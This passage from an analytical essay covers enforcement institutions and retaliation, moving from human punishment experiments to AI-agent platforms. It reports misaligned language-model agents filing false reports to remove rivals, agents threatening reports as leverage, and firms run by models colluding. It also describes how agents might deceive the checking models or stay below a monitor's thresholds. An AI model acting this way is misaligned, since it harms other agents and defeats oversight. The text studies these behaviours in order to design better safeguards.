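Andrighetto and colleagues believe that messages made punishment look legitimate, but they did not ask players whether it looked legitimate to them. The messages may just have helped players agree on how much to give. Players cited the common benefit in more than 70 per cent of their statements and asked for 15 or 16 points on average, close to what these groups went on to give. Many of the compulsory notes were friendly or asked for the full 20 points. Having to write to the target may also offer mild protection against revenge, since people who must explain their revenge may decide against it.

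### When the protected enforcer is wrong

Protecting enforcers from retaliation also protects them when they punish the wrong person. Nobody could strike back at the observers whom Kamei, Sharma and Walker studied. In the British groups where observers could fine one another, they chose to fine players in 28 per cent of cases where both had cooperated. Having more enforcers, each under more pressure to act, made exploitation unprofitable, but it also raised the average loss for these cooperators to 7.6 points each, from 1.6 with a single observer.

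Retaliation sometimes restrains people who punish unfairly, and immunity removes that restraint. Kamei and Putterman's figures allow a rough estimate of what a group would lose. In their best condition, 16.5 per cent of first-stage sanctions were antisocial. At the reply rates given above, about 12 of every 100 sanctions drew a reply, and 7 of those 12 replies went to antisocial punishers, so a ban on replies would have shielded more unjust punishers than just ones. In their worst condition, only about one reply in six went to an antisocial punisher, so the same ban would mostly have protected people who had punished free riders.

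Punishment by bystanders can also restrain unjust enforcers, though it may discourage good ones too. In an experiment by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman that Kamei and Putterman describe, players could punish others for their record of punishing. Those who had punished above-average contributors received about three times as much of this punishment as those who had punished below-average ones. Players then punished high contributors less, but they also punished low contributors slightly less, and average contributions hardly changed.

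A group that gives an enforcer immunity therefore needs other ways to restrain her, beginning with rules that define the offence and limit the fine. If Dan and Ann disagree about how much he owes the group, only a rule they both knew beforehand, not more evidence, can settle the quarrel. A limit on fines also reduces the harm from mistakes, because the expected damage from a retaliation chain is proportional to the sanction that starts it.

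Standards of evidence matter because enforcers don't always check what the target did, as Goeschl and Jarke found with outsiders who had to pay to check. If an enforcer keeps her immunity only when she can show what the target did, she has a reason to find out first. But a demanding standard also lets some offenders go, which weakens deterrence just as forgiveness does. If one guilty player in five escapes punishment this way, a fine of 15 points no longer deters Dan from free riding.

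People also need a way to contest a sanction. If an appeal requires 1 point and returns a 9-point fine to anyone who wins, an innocent player with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects to gain 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2 points. A guilty player with a 5 per cent chance expects to lose about half a point, so he has no reason to appeal. Either player would lose 3 points by retaliating and recover nothing. An appeal is therefore a better option than revenge for a wrongly punished player, provided that the outcome depends on the facts and not on whom he knows.

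None of these experiments let punished players appeal, so the idea that appeals reduce retaliation is an inference. De Vel-Palumbo and colleagues' findings on respectful punishment give it some indirect support. But an angry player might appeal and still retaliate.

Appeals and standards of evidence also depend on whoever administers them. Kamei, Sharma and Walker note that citizens usually control officials only indirectly, and that people may have to enforce norms themselves where the state is corrupt. People who do so again face the retaliation that Locke expected the state to protect them from.

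## Enforcement institutions for AI agents

A platform that hosts AI agents can take over punishment, as Locke wanted the state to do. Software then decides whether an agent broke a rule and applies the sanction, while the agents either report what they see or do nothing. Researchers have tried both arrangements in simulated markets. Both remove some of the opportunities for retaliation described so far, but they leave open who gave the enforcer its authority and what a wrongly punished agent can do.

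### Agents that can report their rivals

Ye and Steinhardt built three environments in which language-model agents compete for 15 rounds. In the first, each agent markets a product on a social network, and 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best. In the second, chatbot services meet in pairs and answer the same request. Five simulated users compare the answers, and the service that more of them prefer wins a point. In the third, the agents fish in a shared lake that starts with 3,000 fish, and each agent may take up to 100 a round. If fewer than 100 fish remain, the fishery closes for everyone.

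The agents receive written norms, which the researchers adapted from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries. Any agent may report any other for breaking these norms, and filing a report costs nothing. A banned agent earns nothing for the rest of the game. Agents can see who has been banned but not who reported whom.

Half of the agents are misaligned. In the main version, Ye and Steinhardt created them by training an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to markets or reports. They trained the other half on good advice and secure code. In three other versions, they gave the misaligned agents aggressive prompts instead of harmful training data. They told the agents to win at all costs in one version, hinted that reports could remove competitors in another, and explicitly told them to use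 reports that way in the third.

The simplest enforcement mechanism removes every reported agent. In the marketing and chatbot environments, agents trained on bad data filed a much larger share of false reports than the others, and the mechanism removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators. In the fishery, the same misaligned agents reported mostly real violators, and the mechanism worked better. The pattern also appeared with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B.

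Some misaligned agents wrote down their motive. One reported a competitor's product because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

### Why false reports pay less in the fishery

Under the enforcer's condition, if reporting is free and anonymity removes the risk of retaliation, an agent gains from filing a report whenever the target's removal is worth anything to it.

If 16 marketing agents share 64 votes, each gets four on average. Removing one raises the average for the other 15 to 4.27, whether or not the removed agent had broken a norm. Similarly, an agent in the chatbot contest that gets a strong rival removed is more likely to meet a weak one next, even if the strong rival had followed the norms.

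In the lake, it matters whom an agent reports. The stock grows fastest, by 225 fish a round, when 1,500 remain after the harvest. At that level, twelve agents could each take about 19 a round indefinitely. Removing an agent that takes 100 saves more than five times as many fish as removing one that takes 19, and may save the fishery. Heavy harvesters are also the most likely to be breaking the norm of sustainable fishing, so a selfish agent's best target has usually broken it.

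Ye and Steinhardt conclude that the misaligned agents reported strategically, but two other differences between the environments could have contributed. Violations are easier to spot in the fishery, where every fisher sees every other fisher's harvest, while marketers see only the most popular posts and a chatbot sees only its last opponent's answer. A careless report is also more likely to name a guilty agent where more agents are guilty. In the transcripts the researchers sampled, their judge model found violations by 55 per cent of fishers but only 31 per cent of marketers.

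Neither difference fully explains the results. The judge found violations by 56 per cent of the chatbots, about the same share as in the fishery, yet false reports were still common in the chatbot setting. In the fishery, agents prompted to win at all costs also filed many false reports, although they could see the harvests too. Reports eliminated most of the agents in those games within three rounds.

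The misaligned agents filed false reports at about the same rate with 16 competitors as with 64, although removing one of 64 marketers raises the average for the rest by only 0.02 votes. This could be because any gain is enough to justify a free report, or because the agents never estimated the gain.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt call automatic removal "Naive" and compare it with four alternatives. In the first, "Checked", a small language model reads the norms, the target's actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's reason. The system removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. But every report requires a check, and an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty.

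Backfire adds a penalty for failed reports. If the check rejects a report, the system removes the reporter.

RepVote keeps a reputation score for each agent as a reporter. If the checks have confirmed $m$ of its reports and rejected $n$, its reputation is

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha + m}{\alpha + \beta + m + n}$$

with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, so a new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target. When that score reaches 2/3, the system checks the target, updates the reputation of everybody who reported it and resets the score. One report from a new agent is therefore enough for a check, while reports from agents with worse records need support.

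An agent can exploit this rule by mixing true and false reports. If it files two true reports for every false one, it keeps its reputation at 2/3 indefinitely. EscRepVote closes this loophole by making each false report count for more than the last:

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha + m}{\alpha + \beta + m + k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}}$$

If the penalty factor $k$ is 3, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. After three false reports and no true ones, the reputation is 2/(2 + 1 + 18), or about 0.10.

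| False reports, with no true ones | Reputation, RepVote | Reputation, EscRepVote | Reports at this reputation that trigger a check, RepVote | The same, EscRepVote | True reports needed to return to 0.67, RepVote | The same, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 36 |

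Under RepVote, two agents with three false reports each can together still trigger a check, while EscRepVote requires seven such agents. The difference grows with time. An agent that files 300 reports can keep its reputation at 2/3 throughout with 100 false ones under RepVote but only 9 under EscRepVote, and it has to build up true reports first.

Regaining a reputation is harder than it looks from the table. A true report counts toward an agent's reputation only after the system has checked it, and the system won't check a discredited agent's report until it has received enough other reports against the same target.

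Reputation affects only which reports the system checks. Under both rules, the target stays unless the check finds a violation, so an innocent agent loses its place only when the checking model makes a mistake. Ignoring reporters with bad records gives that model fewer chances to make a mistake.

### How the five mechanisms performed

A good mechanism removes violators faster than compliant agents. To score this, Ye and Steinhardt plot the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed over the rounds, then compare the area under the curve with the area for random removal. A score of 1 is no better than random, and higher is better. The table gives scores, averaged over eight runs, for agents trained on bad data and agents explicitly told to abuse reports.

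| Mechanism | Marketing, bad training | Chatbots, bad training | Fishery, bad training | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishery, told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
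| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Counting the two milder prompts, there are 12 combinations of environment and misaligned agent, and EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of them. Backfire came first in five, more than any other mechanism, but all five involved agents whose prompts suggested or demanded abuse. With chatbots trained on bad data, Backfire scored 0.72, which is worse than removing agents at random. EscRepVote is the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of misaligned agent it will face. EscRepVote also needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 combinations.

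The scores are too noisy to support fine distinctions. When Ye and Steinhardt varied the penalty factor, using four runs per setting, chatbots told to win at all costs scored 3.13 at a factor of 3, 6.61 at 5, and 3.64 at 7. They attributed such jumps to chance. The advantage of EscRepVote over RepVote is more believable because it appeared in 10 of the 12 combinations.

### Backfire as retaliation by the institution

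Backfire can be read as counter-punishment that the institution carries out for the accused. If an agent reports a rival to get it removed and the report fails, the reporter is removed instead. Unlike Dan, who retaliated against a fine he had earned, the institution is supposed to retaliate only against unjustified accusations. But it punishes an honest mistake the same as a malicious report.

In the marketing example, the threat of removal that makes false reports unprofitable should also strongly discourage honest agents from reporting probable violations. An average agent gains 0.27 votes a round from a successful report, but loses all four of its votes, 15 times as many, if it is removed. A self-interested agent should therefore report only if it is at least 94 per cent sure (15 chances in 16) that the check will confirm the violation. With 64 agents, it would have to be more than 98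 per cent sure.

The simulations do not show whether agents would respond this way. The printed instructions tell agents that a report may get its target banned, but not that a failed report may get the reporter banned. Backfire probably did well against the most abusive agents by removing them after their false reports, rather than by deterring them. If agents knew the rule, misaligned ones might file fewer false reports, and good ones might stop reporting. The same limitation applies to EscRepVote, because agents receive no feedback on which reports the system has checked. An honest reporter at least fares better under EscRepVote, because it loses influence for a mistake instead of being banned.

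Ye and Steinhardt measured false reporting but did not measure feuds between agents. In their game, a removed agent could take no further action, and an agent that survived a report did not learn that anyone had filed it, so no agent could retaliate against a reporter it had identified. The closest behavior to retaliation appeared in a handful of private messages, in which misaligned agents threatened to report competitors as leverage or asked others to report a third agent.

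A retaliatory report may also be true. If Aster reports Birch for holding stock too long, Birch can search Aster's conduct for a real violation and report that. All four alternatives to automatic removal would accept the report, and the two reputation rules would reward Birch for it. Birch's retaliation helps enforce the norm, but it also teaches any agent with violations of its own not to report Birch.

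### A governance graph for a market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested an institution that needs no reports because a program watches the market. In each round, two firms, each run by a language model, decide how much to make of two products. The more they make in total, the lower the price. The firms cannot exchange messages, but each can work out what the other produced. They collude when each specialises in a different product, which raises both prices.

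The institution's rules are written as a governance graph, a map of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active, and evidence of collusion can move it to a warning, then a fine, then suspension. It can return to active by waiting out a warning or suspension, or by improving its conduct. The rules are fixed in a public file before the first round.

The Oracle, a program that uses no language model, compares the firms' output with fixed thresholds and opens a case when it finds signs of collusion. The Controller then applies the sanction and can make only the moves in the graph. It records the case, the evidence and the sanction in a log that allows additions but no changes. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the rules, so an auditor can see which version applied.

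Fines take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200 dollars. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give this condition for deterrence:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here $p$ is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, $S$ is the expected loss from the sanction, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose a firm earns 1,000 dollars a round by colluding and 800 by competing. A fine of 35 per cent of its earnings, or 350 dollars, deters collusion only if the probability of a sanction is at least 57 per cent, whereas a fine of 100 per cent requires a probability of only 20 per cent.

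The researchers paired each of three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. In one condition the firms had no rules, in another their prompts prohibited collusion, and in the third they were subject to the governance graph.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
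|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit, in dollars | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had little effect on average. It reduced collusion between copies of Grok-4 Fast but increased it between copies of GPT-5 Mini.

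The firms triggered sanctions despite the threat of them. The institution acted against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also turned down 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. If it had required a shorter duration, it would have suspended firms far more often.

Comparing the graph with the written ban does not isolate the effect of sanctions. Firms under the ban read the same text every round, while firms under the graph read a notice about their own standing that also advised them to diversify across products. That advice might have reduced specialisation even without fines. A condition with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

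The level of collusion is also calculated from the same two features that the Oracle looks for and the institution punished: specialisation and products dominated by one firm. Firms could therefore reduce this measure by learning to make some of each product, while still keeping prices high in another way. Average profit fell by 16 per cent, which suggests that firms did lose some of the gains from collusion, although Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the fines.

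### Who authorises the enforcer

In the reporting simulations, the platform authorises every agent to report violations and makes it their responsibility, but keeps the power to check and remove. In the market experiment, the researchers tried several versions of the rules, chose one and then held it fixed. Unlike the Ugandan farmers, who elected their monitors, the agents in both cases had no say in the rules or who enforced them, and were not asked whether they accepted the enforcer.

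Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title, that institutions should not rely on this acceptance. People often follow norms out of moral commitment, emotion or concern for their reputation, but AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. The institution should therefore rely on formal sanctions large enough to make every violation unprofitable. These sanctions would have institutional backing but not legitimacy, so an agent would have no reason to comply where the institution cannot detect violations.

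*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, notes that language models learn from human text and may respond to disapproval from other agents. It leaves open whether they do and suggests testing this in simulations. It also suggests that the answer may depend on the relationship between the agents, for example on whether the disapproving agent is a subordinate or works for another organisation.

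Under the proposal's own sanction, an agent that observes a breach reports it. Once someone has verified the report, every agent that deals with the offender reduces the offender's standing in proportion to the breach, and restores it after the offender has put things right. The proposal models this on a hunting band in which even the lowest-ranking members could snub an accomplished hunter until he rejoined the group. It also ties each agent to a legal person, so a sanction on the agent also affects someone who can be held responsible.

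For a deployed agent, the acceptance of the person directing it may matter more than the agent's own. The firm behind Birch chooses its instructions, and if the firm thinks a platform is biased, it can tell Birch to resist, or take its business elsewhere. The firm would have reason to suspect bias if the platform also sold office supplies and so gained customers by suspending Birch. The claim that such suspicion leads to resistance is an inference from the taking game. It is about the people who direct agents, so it doesn't assume that agents feel suspicion.

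### Whether a punished agent can contest the sanction

In the reporting simulations, the checking model receives the reporter's reason and the target's recent actions, but no defence from the target. If Aster reported Birch for its six-hour reservation, the model would get Aster's complaint and the reservation, but not the record of the failed payment in Birch's files. Removal is also final, so an agent removed by mistake stays out until the end of the game.

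Better models make fewer mistakes, but their verdicts still differ. Ye and Steinhardt compared the model they used to label violators with a more expensive one. Their verdicts differed on 11 per cent of marketers, 19 per cent of chatbots and 19 per cent of fishers. Of the 498 chatbots that the cheaper model labelled as violators, the more expensive one cleared 60. An appeal from one model to another therefore needs a rule about which verdict stands, and borderline cases may need a person to decide.

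Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future systems could follow a cheap check with an expensive one. An appeals process would let the accused agent decide when to request the second check. If a platform removed 100 agents and 20 of them appealed, it would pay for 20 expensive checks instead of one for every report. Guilty agents would also appeal if appeals were free, but a platform could discourage them by applying EscRepVote's reputation formula for false reports to failed appeals. This extension of the mechanism is untested.

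The governance graph gives an accused firm better material for a defence, since the log records the evidence and the rule behind every sanction. Pierucci and colleagues intend such logs for audits and for settling disputes. However, the graph in the market experiment has no status for a firm whose sanction is under dispute. It provides ways to recover, but recovery does not clear the firm of the offence. Suppose a breakdown stops a firm from making one of its products for several rounds. The Oracle checks only output, so it may classify this as specialisation, and the firm then has to go through recovery for an offence it did not commit.

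Human oversight would not automatically fix this. In Pierucci and colleagues' framework, human regulators can follow sanctions on a dashboard, but the Controller can only make moves that the graph contains. A regulator could therefore reverse a fine only if the graph included a move for doing so. The designers could add a "contested" standing, in which the institution holds the fine until someone reviews the case. Pierucci and colleagues already mention compulsory escrow, in which a neutral party holds the money, as a possible economic sanction.

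### Whether punished agents can reach the enforcer

Removal protects reporters completely within the simulations, because a removed agent cannot act. On a real platform, the firm behind the agent may be able to retaliate through other agents or a new account. Ye and Steinhardt propose temporary suspensions and limits on how often an agent can act, which would reduce the harm from mistaken sanctions. These milder sanctions protect reporters less. A suspended agent returns, and it may have worked out who reported it.

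Hiding the reporter's name does not always prevent retaliation. In the chatbot contest, only the opponent sees an agent's answer in full, so an agent suspended for its last answer could easily guess who reported it. It could then file a false report against that opponent. Under EscRepVote, a reporter with a clean record loses half its reputation for a false report, and one with many true reports loses less. An agent with a long honest record can therefore retaliate occasionally without serious damage to its reputation.

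Nobody files reports in the governance-graph market, so there is no reporter to attack. The firms also cannot attack the Oracle or the Controller, because they can only choose quantities. An agent with access to e-mail, code or the platform's own systems would have more ways to attack, and might also try to deceive the enforcer. Ye and Steinhardt warn that a sophisticated agent could target the language models that check reports. The Oracle is harder to deceive with words because it applies fixed thresholds to numbers, but a firm that knew the thresholds could stay just below them.

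Firms may still be able to harm each other through the institution. Under its rules, a fined firm gets no relief while the market remains too concentrated. With two firms, the limit corresponds to a market split of about 77 to 23. A rival could, in principle, keep a fined firm from recovering by giving up one of the products and leaving that firm with the whole market for it. Retaliating this way would be expensive, because the rival would lose those sales and might itself be fined for specialising. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report any firm doing this, but they recommend testing such institutions for loopholes.

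The arrangement in *Law at the Speed of AI* spreads the sanction over many enforcers. If Birch deals with ten firms and each cuts its business with Birch by a fifth, Birch loses a fifth of its trade and would have to retaliate against all ten to get back at everyone who punished it. People who punish together are protected in the same way. The arrangement depends heavily on the verification step, because one wrong finding leads all ten firms to punish an innocent agent. Birch can also still retaliate against only the weakest firm to deter the others.

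### When two institutions claim the same agents

Each simulation has a single institution, but an agent that trades for a firm may answer to several. Suppose the wholesalers' platform forbids holding stock for more than an hour, while Birch's trade association allows six. The platform suspends Birch for its reservation. The association considers the suspension unjustified and penalises Aster, which made the report. The platform treats this penalty as retaliation against a reporter and suspends the members who carry it out. Both institutions are enforcing their own rules, like the agents with different standards of fairness in the coin game, and the conflict now involves every agent that answers to either institution.

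Institutions that agree about an offence can still punish it twice. In the market experiment, a second-level fine takes 75 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, so two institutions with these rules would take 150 per cent if both fined the firm for the same conduct. Even if each institution had designed its fine to be proportionate, the firm could reasonably call the total excessive, and in people harsher sanctions provoke more retaliation.

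Sharing records between platforms raises a similar difficulty. It would stop an agent with three false reports on one platform from starting again at 2/3 on the next, but an agent wrongly punished on one platform would carry that mistake to all the others. Sharing the evidence along with the verdict would let the second platform check the case itself, though this would take extra work.

Pierucci and colleagues expect designers to build complex institutions by layering simple ones, such as one for compliance and one for reputation, and to specify how they interact. This can work when one designer controls all the layers. Ye and Steinhardt note that real platforms can run several enforcement tools at once, and that nobody knows whether the combination would be easier or harder to abuse. The log in the market experiment would help to sort out a dispute afterwards, because the fingerprint on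 each entry identifies the exact rules behind a sanction, but an agent could not use it to decide which of two sets of rules to obey.

Separate institutions would have to agree on that before a dispute arises. They could decide, for instance, that the platform where a transaction takes place judges it, that the others recognise the verdict without adding a penalty, and that no institution punishes a report made in good faith to another. The last rule would have protected Aster in the example. It would also protect a false reporter who could plausibly claim to have made a mistake, so the institution that received the report would still need to record how often that reporter had been wrong.
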